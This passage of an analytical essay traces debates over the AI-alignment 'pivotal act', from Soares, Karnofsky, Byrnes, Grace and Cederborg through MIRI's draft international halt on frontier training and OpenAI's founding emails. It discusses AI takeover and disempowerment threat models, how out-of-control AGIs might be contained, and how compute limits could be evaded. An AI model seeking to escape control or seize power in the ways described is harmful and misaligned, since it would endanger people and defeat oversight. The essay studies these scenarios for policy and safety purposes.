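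Bensinger offered to publicly encourage people to take pivotal processes seriously, while saying that he gave them about a 2 to 5% chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved. In return, he hoped that Kulveit, Critch and others would do the same for pivotal acts at their own low odds. Each side would give up little, but Kulveit's odds are almost the reverse of Bensinger's. If the odds are read as shares of survivable worlds, stigmatizing pivotal acts would be worthwhile for Kulveit once the benefit exceeded about a twentieth of the harm, whereas for Bensinger the benefit would have to be at least 19 times the harm.

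## Restatements and revisions by alignment researchers, from October 2022

Critics of pivotal acts had asked what right a small group would have to settle everyone's future. Soares, who then ran MIRI, answered them in October 2022, one day after a post on what it means to call an AGI safe. Other researchers then reworked the idea. Some made the act smaller or spread it out, and others asked whether ending the race would be enough.

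### A low bar for "safe"

In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, Soares (2022) adopted Yudkowsky's low standard of safety, which tolerates a risk of up to 50% that the AGI will kill over a billion people. He disliked the phrase "AI safety" because people often take it to mean that humanity wins if somebody builds a harmless but useless AI, or that nobody should ever take a risk. He wanted AI to produce a near-optimal future and thought humanity should eventually build superintelligences, so in his view an AI had to be both safe and able to end the acute risk period.

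One LessWrong reader asked whether Soares would really release an AI with a 25% chance of killing over a billion people, and said the post did not reassure them that AI researchers were better than Stalin. But Soares was not recommending such odds. He compared the problem to a probabilistic circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. An engineer can run it repeatedly and take the majority answer, and about 13,500 independent runs reduce the chance of a wrong majority to about 1%. Similarly, Soares argued, anyone who got the risk below 50% with an AGI powerful enough to matter would have solved most of alignment and could easily reduce the risk much further.

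Nobody can deploy an AGI 13,500 times and count the results, so the comparison is weaker than it seems. A commenter asked whether two such AGIs in parallel universes would have only a 25% chance of both killing a billion people. The answer depends on what the 50% measures. It is yes if the danger comes from chance, such as the random numbers that start a training run, which was another commenter's example. If the 50% expresses doubt about whether a theory of alignment is correct, both universes would probably have the same outcome, and the developers could lower the risk only by finding out whether the theory is true.

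On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called aogara cited Critch and rejected any plan for an AI that performs a pivotal act. The commenter wanted several layers of protection, including monitoring, robustness, alignment and careful deployment. Bensinger replied that a successful pivotal act would need all of these too, and asked what would protect the world once an ordinary consumer could train a deadly AGI on a home computer.

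The commenter expected governments and companies to stay far ahead of individuals, so that their AIs could contain a home-made AGI by denying it resources and exposing its plans. The commenter also thought governments could be competent, citing the small number of nuclear states and American controls on selling advanced chips to China. But the commenter would be much more open to dramatic acts if one laboratory looked likely to invent a single AGI able to destroy the world fairly soon. Their disagreement therefore depended largely on whether strong AIs in responsible hands can contain weaker ones.

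A participant who shared Soares's outlook listed three ways to stop AGI from spreading. People could use current technology, for example by banning GPUs outside one central project and monitoring the whole world. They could instead use early AGI, or develop and use something else, such as brain emulation. The participant thought the ban impossible and the other two options promising, and guessed that an excellent organisation was more likely to save the world than a government, because few governments in history have been exceptionally competent. MIRI later favoured a version of the first option.

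### Handing the future back

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares agreed with the critics that a small group must not directly decide how the future goes. Ideally, he wrote, a competent worldwide collaboration would steer the arrival of AGI, but since none exists, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it. He argued that this group should make the world stable, so that nobody is about to destroy it with AGI, and then leave the question of what to do with the universe to a process that lets moral views keep developing. He thought it would be a tragedy for any modern company, government or society to fix its morals in place for ever, just as it would have been if the Romans had done so.

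Soares thought a group could avoid much of the problem by ending the acute risk period before making any lasting decisions, since science does well when it can take its time. He also argued that a team able to end the danger without killing everyone would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people tend to want to hand the decisions to others. As far as he knew, every serious alignment researcher was trying to avoid leaving their own mark on the future.

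The argument about sane and competent teams is the most important one, and it is a guess about character. In 2018, Yudkowsky said he would be "pretty much okay" with giving Christiano or Shulman the keys to the universe, because he expected them to hand the keys back later. A commenter who had shown this remark to many people reported that some thought it obvious and others thought it naive about power.

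Even if Soares was right about researchers, other people might be giving the orders. One LessWrong critic described the smallest of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts as an act of war against every country it affected. The critic wrote that most groups that seized power while promising to help people had abused it, so nobody would or should trust a promise to give it up. The critic also argued that any government that understood the plan and believed in it would at best detain the team, and that others would try to steal the AI during development because it would serve their purposes equally well. Soares's proposal relies on a promise to restore everyone's choice afterwards instead of on consent beforehand, and outsiders cannot check that promise before the act.

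Another commenter denied that anyone could hand over the future without influencing it. The commenter cited the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track for several stations and then separate. Ordinary life takes place on the shared track, but a civilisation with superintelligence would travel far beyond it. Any method of working out what people would want then requires choosing a branch, and the choice expresses the chooser's values. The commenter did not object to making this choice but wanted Soares to stop describing the method as neutral.

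A defender replied that Soares meant only that operators should not favour their own values over other people's. The defender expected people to agree, on reflection, about matters such as slavery, and thought they could live differently where only their tastes differed. This reading makes the promise easier to keep, but somebody still has to decide which disagreements are about taste.

Alex Flint doubted that the group's small size was a problem. He wanted good decisions, whether large or small groups made them, and said that some of humanity's wisest moves, such as ending smallpox and landing on the moon, had not looked like worldwide collaborations. Smallpox is a poor example, because the World Health Organization ran the eradication campaign with the support of both superpowers. Flint also thought it humbler to call a pivotal act quite plausibly necessary than to rule one out. The reply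 was that a view should fit the evidence, so putting the chance that an act is necessary at 20% is not more reasonable than putting it at 90% just because 20% is closer to 50%.

### A minefield, a defence and a delay

Soares kept the single act but changed what should follow it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead divided up the act in *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022). He pictured careful and careless AI developers crossing the same minefield, where anyone who steps on a mine may kill everybody. The careful developers have to move fast enough to stay ahead of the careless ones, but slowly enough to avoid the mines.

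Karnofsky described several steps that careful developers could take. They could use their AIs for alignment research, look for evidence of danger and warn others, and share safety methods while keeping dangerous knowledge secret. They could also help monitor other projects, and deploy AIs widely enough that a dangerous newcomer would find few opportunities left. Christiano had proposed similar uses of AI in his reply to Yudkowsky. No single step has to end the danger, so developers can start before they have an AI able to do something decisive. But they have to stay ahead throughout, and monitoring protects people only if someone can stop the projects it detects.

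In October 2022, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AGI, asked in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* whether AGIs that careful people had already built and kept under control could protect everyone from an AGI that somebody careless built later. He was pessimistic, because an attacker may need only one weak point, while defenders have to protect power grids, food supplies, computers and people's health all at once. The defenders' AGIs would also have handicaps that an out-of-control AGI would not, since their owners would obey the law, hesitate to trust them with important systems, and spend time and money keeping them under control.

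Byrnes's analysis supports the step in the pivotal act argument that the commenter on Soares's post had disputed. It does not assume that one AI leaps far ahead, because a careless developer can be dangerous years after careful ones succeed. The conclusion is weaker if society has time to adapt. Defenders could protect water systems and screen orders for dangerous DNA before the out-of-control AGI appeared, and an AGI with little money and few chips might be easier to contain.

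Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thought the community was wrong about which plans were realistic. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) she parodied years of conversations in which people set out to build a godlike AI that would remake the world, gave up because it was too hard, and then dismissed slowing AI down as unrealistic because it would require coordinating too many people. She pointed out that people often hold back from valuable technologies, as medical researchers do when ethical rules forbid useful experiments. She also disputed the assumption that everyone must race, because racing faster is a bad choice even for a selfish competitor if the winner is likely to die with everyone else.

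Grace was right that heroic plans had received a more generous hearing than political ones, as the replies to Critch show. Her examples are weaker evidence of how long restraint can last, since few involved a technology nearly as commercially valuable as AI. A delay can still be part of a pivotal act in the strict sense. One LessWrong commenter's default example was to delay AGI by ten years and use the time to solve alignment. The commenter expected alignment to be much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but not easy enough to solve within a lead of about six months.

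The four accounts change different features of the original idea.

| Account | Actor | Tool | Consent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Whoever first has a controllable AGI | One powerful AGI | Restored afterwards | A sudden act, then unhurried reflection |
| Karnofsky | Careful developers, with help from governments | Many AIs with partial uses | Needed for some steps, such as monitoring | Gradual, for as long as careless projects remain a threat |
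| Byrnes | Anyone able to stop careless developers | Something stronger than ordinary defensive AGIs | Hard to reconcile with ordinary laws and norms | Before careless developers have AGI, and lasting afterwards |
| Grace | Governments, companies and researchers | No AI required | Persuasion, norms and regulation | Starts at once, and even a delay helps |

### Does shutting down rivals buy time?

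Soares's plan relies on a long, calm period after the act. In October 2024 Thomas Cederborg challenged this assumption in a post first titled *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*. He imagined a limited AI that shuts down every competing project, uploads a team of designers, keeps them sane, and guarantees that the next AI they build will pursue exactly the goal they choose. He argued that the team might still have to hurry because of "internal time pressure", which could come, for example, from a dispute among the designers over what to build next.

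The team would then have little time to check whether its chosen goal was a good one. Cederborg called this checking "alignment target analysis" and wanted people to start it immediately. An AI that guarantees the designers will achieve their chosen goal also removes the chance that an attempt to pursue a bad goal will fail harmlessly. Cederborg thought some proposed goals, including a variant of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, could lead to something far worse than extinction if somebody successfully built them into an AI.

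Wentworth objected to Cederborg's title. Citing the Arbital entry, he wrote that an act that does not buy ample time is not pivotal. Another user, Martin Randall, pointed out that under the same entry, uploading fifty researchers is pivotal even though they might still fail. Wentworth marked his agreement. Randall asked Cederborg to keep the title, saying Cederborg had used the phrase correctly by both the definition and common usage.

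Cederborg replaced "a Pivotal Act AI" with "shutting down all competing AI projects". Under the Arbital definition a pivotal act has to be good, and he did not want to imply that launching his limited AI was good, because it might lead to a terrible alignment target. He also collected examples of people, including Critch and Wentworth, apparently using "pivotal act" as shorthand for shutting down all rival projects. People can recognise a pivotal act in this sense by what somebody does, whereas under the Arbital definition they have to judge how much the act improves humanity's chances. Another commenter remarked that nobody may be able to know that in advance.

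Cederborg invented a second case to show that a truly pivotal act could also leave little time. In it, the UN Security Council authorises "Dave" to launch an AI that saves humanity from near-certain extinction. Internal pressure then forces a global electorate to choose the next AI's goal quickly. All the options are excellent except one, which adds up everybody's preferences after putting them on a common scale. Nobody notices that an AI with this goal would gently persuade people over a few dozen generations to let humanity die out. A simulated judge who can veto the outcome turns out to be too anxious to object.

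Cederborg claimed only that a pivotal act *might* not buy much time, so one coherent example is enough to support this. But he had to stipulate a lot to construct it, including the internal pressure itself, so it gives little idea of how likely the problem is. The example is mainly useful for distinguishing a pause in the race between projects from enough time for one project to decide well, which the shorthand treats as the same.

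People also disagreed about whether the term implies acting alone. In another LessWrong exchange, one participant argued that a pivotal act need not be unilateral, and that an ordinary moratorium would count as one if it worked. This participant suggested that limited AIs could strengthen a moratorium through better cybersecurity and tighter control of chips, and could supply advances in biotechnology to reduce what is lost by waiting. The other participant still called any act that relied on superhuman enforcement tools unilateral, even with a government behind it, because it would surprise almost everyone else with influence over the future.

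### The idea in 2025 and 2026

Researchers kept using the idea, but it drew less attention on LessWrong, where it had spread. In the site's index of posts on pivotal acts, the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky has 261 points and Byrnes's post has 212, but Cederborg's has only 12. Otto Barten's August 2025 post, *We should think about the pivotal act again. Here's a better version of it*, has 11. The corresponding index on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research, is still a stub with three posts, the latest from October 2022. These figures partly reflect how well known the writers are, and the indexes omit relevant work, including Soares's defence of pivotal acts. Posts and comments still linked to *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* in 2026, including a June post on aligning superintelligent humans.

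Some researchers favoured a more modest use of AI. In *AI for AI Safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people should direct AI labour towards making AI safer, measuring its risks and restraining its development. He hoped for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to speed up this work greatly but cannot take over, given the safeguards around them. Yudkowsky had rejected a similar proposal from Ngo in 2021 because he thought such an AI would already have to be well aligned. Carlsmith's answer relies partly on safeguards that would contain an AI even if its goals were bad.

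Any careful company could do this research with many copies of an ordinary AI system, and would need little consent from outsiders because the work does not interfere with their property. The company could also improve its methods gradually. But the research would not by itself stop a rival. Even after AIs had found a way to align powerful systems, somebody would still have to get careless developers to use it, so the fourth step of the original argument would remain.

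*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, goes further and questions whether the danger has to arrive as an event. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AIs gradually take over these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to serve human needs, even if every AI does what its owner asks and nobody stages a coup. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, and people could lose control of the future without any moment at which an emergency team should have acted.

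In *All of Andrew_Critch's Comments + Replies*, which collects his Alignment Forum posts, Critch gave a 35% probability to extinction through a loss-of-control event and a further 50% to extinction through what he called industrial dehumanization, without such an event. On those figures, an act that only stopped rogue AIs would leave more than half of the danger in place. Stopping AI development altogether might prevent both, but the halt would have to last much longer, because the second danger would return as soon as companies began replacing people again.

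He also argued that predicting whether purely technical research, including alignment research, will help or harm human flourishing requires a social model of how people, businesses and governments will use the results. That applies to his own example of an AI immune system as much as to MIRI's task AGI, since a network that disables rogue AIs would not stop obedient ones from displacing people. By then he was working on a service that uses AI to gather patients' medical records, research their questions and prepare them for doctors' appointments.

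## MIRI's turn from building aligned AGI to seeking an international halt

MIRI gave up on the pivotal act while other researchers were revising it. Its 2017 plan depended on developers understanding their AGI well enough to trust it with a decisive task, and MIRI's research was supposed to make that understanding possible. By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders no longer expected the research to succeed. They spent about three years looking for another plan, then decided to seek an agreement between governments to keep anyone from building superhuman AI until people know how to do it safely.

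### The research that failed

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Researchers had been looking for new foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that produces today's neural networks, hoping to make parts of an AI's thinking transparent to its builders. Soares did not know whether they had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. But the work was going too slowly to affect the first AGI systems, which was reason enough to stop.

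After MIRI's leaders lost faith in their own alignment proposals, their opinion of other people's did not improve. They listed three research programmes the organisation might pursue, none of which involved governments. It could house a range of approaches, commit to a new one, or carry over ideas from the old one.

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to help either. In the September 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said he had written fiction about a world that halted progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but that Earth was never going to do that.

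On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". According to an explanation that he and Soares endorsed, the title was an April Fool's joke but nearly all the rest was serious. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a critical reply, summarises the post as arguing that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible strategy. On this argument, people should try to maximise the log odds of survival, and "dying with dignity" is the right frame of mind for doing so. The critic found this frame of mind demoralising and doubted that it would help anyone improve the odds.

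If p is the chance of survival, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Raising p from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log odds, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. Someone who thinks survival very unlikely can therefore count a single percentage point as a large achievement. The Arbital definition of a pivotal act had excluded gains that small, so under the new measure people could do worthwhile work even if no pivotal act was available.

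In the comments, one reader estimated that policy had a more than 50% chance of working if people tried it seriously. Yudkowsky, who had given up on the technical plan but did not yet have a political one, replied with the same challenge he gave Critch that month, to get gain-of-function research banned first.

### A worldwide shutdown

On 29 March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) explained why he had not signed it. He thought the moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

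He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He would have liked an exception for AIs trained only on biology, but was ready to drop it if it complicated matters. He said that if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and that nuclear-armed allies should say openly that they would accept some risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk from large training runs.

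In 2001 Yudkowsky had argued that a ban would only leave AI to states that ignored it and eventually to a lone hacker. His 2023 proposal addresses part of this objection with the falling cap and the use of force against outsiders. In the article, he gives a modest reason for changing his mind. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing that AGI might cause extinction, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it, which gave him "a tiny flash of hope". He later wrote on LessWrong that he was still no great optimist about policy and that there was "just nothing else left". This remark probably describes the change better, since he could prefer a halt without thinking it likely once his estimate of every alternative had fallen so far.

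The airstrike proposal provoked an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post quoting *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One participant objected that attacking a country that never signed a treaty does not count as enforcing it. Another answered that a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and flagrantly built such weapons could also expect retaliation, possibly military. This participant expected diplomatic or economic pressure to make most small countries shut down a rogue data centre without an attack. A third cited Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, neither of which led to war. Someone replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

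Yudkowsky later clarified that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refused to join. He meant that governments should destroy a data centre that might kill everyone, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. This rules out the most extreme reading but leaves the hardest case, in which a strike on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, and the Israeli examples provide little evidence about that case.

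### Policy and communication before research

In January 2024, MIRI announced in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it was putting policy and communications ahead of research, after what it described as several years of reorienting. Malo Bourgon became chief executive at about the same time. MIRI (2024) explained in its April newsletter that it had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time.

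MIRI also became more open about its work. Most of its 2017 research had stayed unpublished, and in 2021 Yudkowsky would not name the pivotal act he preferred. In the new strategy, MIRI described candour as a good default and a way to bring its main ideas into the Overton window. A project that intends to act alone has to hide its methods from rivals, but governments cannot negotiate a treaty about a danger they have not heard of. MIRI (2025) still presented the shift that April as a decision to communicate its understanding of the problem, because trends in the field increasingly pointed to disaster.

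A halt also needs a purpose, because it only postpones the danger if nobody uses the time. In a footnote to the 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky wrote that they did not think humanity should attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to become smarter first, for example by uploading, and to leave alignment to those smarter people. Uploading had also been Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act on Arbital, but there an AGI designed the scanner. Under a halt, people would have to develop uploading without an AGI, and early in his career he had judged that this would take too long. A halt that lasted decades would remove that objection.

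### Why a safe first project dropped out

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anybody built it "using anything remotely like current techniques". The case for a pivotal act assumed that the first group might build a safe AGI and would then have to stop the rest. On the book's account, the first group is as dangerous as the others, so nobody has a safe AGI to act with, and somebody still has to stop all the developers, including the leader.

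Two months later, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which set out how governments might carry out a halt. They began from the book's claim but did not ask readers to accept all of it. They argued that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since regulators of nuclear plants guard against far smaller risks. They added that people worried about mass unemployment, war or the concentration of power could support a halt without worrying about misaligned AI.

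The draft compares a halt with the main alternatives:

- **Regulating and licensing developers.** Regulators do not know how to align advanced AI any better than companies do.
- **Strengthening defences.** Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would win eventually, attackers may get there first.
- **Having early AGIs solve alignment.** An AGI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and a stronger one may not be trustworthy.
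- **A pause by some countries only.** An American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

The last estimate resembles Yudkowsky's figure of two years in *AGI Ruin*. He used that figure to argue that somebody must act with an AGI before others caught up, while Scher and colleagues use theirs to argue that a halt must cover the whole world.

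### Limits on training and research

The agreement would regulate training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs in the process, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
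| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the agreement's technical body makes an exception |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation companies had already used to train some models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. Countries could keep using the models they had. Because many of these were already public, the agreement would not try to recall them, but it would try to prevent anyone from improving them much.

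Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility under inspection. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster just below the limit could therefore train only a small model in a reasonable time.

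Better algorithms would undermine this arithmetic. Research has cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP could do what takes 10²⁴ today, and 16 chips could do in a week what the agreement bans outright. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation by a factor of about 7, or roughly two years' progress. The draft therefore bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips.

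The research ban is the most intrusive part of the proposal and probably the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can look for chips, which are expensive, draw a great deal of power and come from a handful of suppliers. To find banned research, they would have to interview researchers, track where they work and protect informants. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to building the best models. Those critical staff are few enough to monitor now. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed, so the halt would be most reliable against the methods that companies already use.

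Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that their draft's measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them then, but that delay could make them inadequate. At the time, they thought it was not obvious that running existing AIs could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Once AIs can do a large share of AI research, inspectors will have to check what people use them for as well as whether anyone is training new ones, and Scher and colleagues warn that this may be impossible.

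### Who decides, and who enforces

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council would act only by consensus and could overrule the technical body. Parties could request surprise inspections, and a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But because approval requires consensus, either founding member could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on the two countries to monitor each other with their own intelligence services, and both would receive everything the technical body learns.

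If sanctions and other pressure failed, any party could take "Protective Actions" against a country or group that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing AI facilities. The attacker could use no more force than necessary, and would have to state publicly what would make it stop and stop when that happened. It could not annex territory or change the government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

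The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack, so applying it to a training run is a considerable stretch. The precedents include the Stuxnet sabotage and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They show that states will use force to try to stop a dangerous programme, but they are weaker evidence that force succeeds, and Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent proves only that a measure is possible. The draft also models its preamble on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It acknowledges that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite that treaty, but a single such failure with superintelligence could be fatal.

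A commenter on the TIME article had argued that risking nuclear war makes sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, is over 99% sure of doom, but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts the risk below 20%. Scher and colleagues think 10% is enough to justify their agreement. But whether to bomb a particular building depends on how much danger that building adds, which neither figure measures. A training run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would resemble dozens that had already happened without disaster, yet the draft agreement instructs parties to assume that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. This makes cheating harder to excuse, but it also gives a government that wants to attack a rival an easy justification. The Council is supposed to review every attack afterwards, but it could not condemn one by the United States or China without that country's consent.

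### The old plan beside the new

| | Plan of 2017 | Draft agreement of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One careful project with a lead over its rivals | A coalition of states led by the United States and China |
| Tool | A minimal aligned AGI | Chip tracking, inspections, research bans, and force as a last resort |
| Consent | Not needed from anyone outside the project | Given by states that join, but not by those that stay out |
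| Time | A short window after the first AGI, followed by a stable period | Before AGI, lasting perhaps for decades |

Both plans aim for a long period when nobody is about to destroy the world. In 2008 Yudkowsky had classed a halt as nearly hopeless because it needs everyone to cooperate. To get around this, the draft would have two powerful governments persuade or compel the rest. This requires far fewer parties to agree than a unanimous plan would, but it allows coercion.

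An international halt could arguably be called a pivotal act by states, since the definition does not require an AI or a single actor. It would also resemble Yudkowsky's imaginary machines that melt GPUs. In both cases, someone would decide that nobody may build AGI, disable the hardware of those who tried, and keep enforcing the rule until it was safe to lift it.

MIRI's change of plan also weakens Yudkowsky's old argument that no act available without superhuman AI could end the danger. The draft presents such an act as technically sufficient and lacking only political will. This does not contradict his claim that no *weak* pivotal act exists, which concerned harmless AIs that could do what people cannot. But it shows that the obstacle was always partly a lack of political will, as Ngo's 2021 proposals had assumed, and people can become more willing once they see the evidence.

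Defenders of a halt can reply that it differs in kind from a pivotal act because it relies on consent and ordinary means. The point about means is stronger. A halt doesn't require anyone to align a dangerous AI on the first attempt, and governments can correct a badly chosen threshold, whereas a misaligned AGI might leave nobody to correct it. Governments would also negotiate in public, which would prevent most of the distrust that Critch expected inside and around a secret project. Some distrust might still arise, because a state that expects a halt has a reason to hide chips beforehand, and the draft treats secret state facilities as a growing danger.

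Countries would consent to the agreement to different degrees. The United States and China would agree to limits on themselves, which the 2017 plan did not ask of anyone outside the project. Other members would have less control, because the Council could bring amendments into force by its own consensus. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment, and would still face attack if it then pursued superintelligence. Countries that never joined would not have consented at all. For them, the agreement would differ from a pivotal act mainly in that governments, not a company, would make the threat, and would first give them a chance to join.

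The halt becomes a pivotal act in the strict sense only if people use the time well. The draft suggests lifting it after alignment researchers have built up years of success, experts agree that their methods work, and a cautious project exists under global monitoring. Soares and Yudkowsky propose using the time to make humans smarter, which is in tension with part of the draft. The draft allows for restrictions on connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, in case that leads to superintelligence, but uploading a mind would probably require such a map. Yudkowsky had expressed the same worry about detailed brain scans in his writing on Arbital.

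It is also unclear what to do if governments refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before, and that the book was the closest available evidence of whether it could do them.

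One LessWrong commenter had earlier imagined using an aligned AGI to upload people without physically interfering with anyone, but no longer thought AI-enabled pivotal acts were the best way forward. The commenter now favoured research on human enhancement and international bans on dangerous technology. Another participant suggested considering less consensual options only if this approach failed. The original commenter asked how anyone would know it had failed, since by the time they were sure, it would probably be too late to start preparing an aligned AGI, and thought it might be too late already.

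## What frontier AI companies have said about decisive leads

MIRI's 2017 plan needed a careful project with a lead over its rivals. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch took comfort that the successful labs did "not seem to espouse" the philosophy behind such plans. In their charters, essays and policies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposes using AGI to destroy or disable a competitor's hardware, which mostly supports Critch's impression.

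But both companies say they need to be at or near the front, so it matters what they would do with a lead. A company could force its rivals to stop, as in a pivotal act, but this would take power they cannot resist. It could slow down for a few months to do safety work and still stay ahead, if its lead were longer than the delay. Or it could use its prominence to get others to copy its practices and accept laws modelled on them, which would take hardly any lead.

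### OpenAI's founders and the "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI was founded partly to keep others from taking the lead in AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Given that, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's replies to it. Altman shared Yudkowsky's premise that others will build AGI if you don't. He concluded that the right people should build it first, but did not say what they should then do about other developers.

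Musk distrusted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google-owned DeepMind. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk complaining in 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and saying it would be very bad news if the company won. This is a rival's accusation, so it is weak evidence of what DeepMind intended.

In 2017 the founders began to suspect one another in the same way. OpenAI says it realised early that year that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led its research, guessed in July that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. The founders negotiated over a new structure that could raise such sums, and Musk wanted to run it.

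On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and another co-founder, Greg Brockman. He called the negotiation the highest-stakes conversation he and Brockman had ever taken part in, according to the text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiation had shown that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. The email also said that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", as Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* reports. Musk feared that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, and Sutskever and Brockman argued that it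 therefore made no sense to adopt a structure in which Musk could become the dictator himself.

Musk replied that this was "the final straw" and told them either to leave and do something on their own or to carry on as a nonprofit. He left OpenAI less than six months later.

Musk and OpenAI released these emails during their court fight, so the selection may be partial. But the founders wrote them in private, before they had any reason to reassure the public. They evidently believed that the first AGI could give whoever controlled it a decisive strategic advantage, and they saw this as a danger that the company's structure should prevent. The passages above don't mention using the advantage to stop other projects, so the emails support Critch's remark in the case of OpenAI's founders. They also show why it would have been hard to trust such a company with a limited pivotal act, since its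 founders did not trust each other with control.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI said that a race late in AGI development might leave no time for safety precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

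This is nearly the reverse of a pivotal act, because the company that is behind stops voluntarily instead of being forced to by the leader. If every company kept such a promise, the leader could slow down without fear of being overtaken. However, the promise applies only when OpenAI is behind, and OpenAI decides whether the other project is safe enough and close enough to building AGI. That judgment may be biased, since companies tend to think themselves the most careful. The condition for stopping is also hard to apply in a close race. If a rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI is three months behind, OpenAI's own chance is probably almost as good, and its staff could argue that nobody is clearly ahead.

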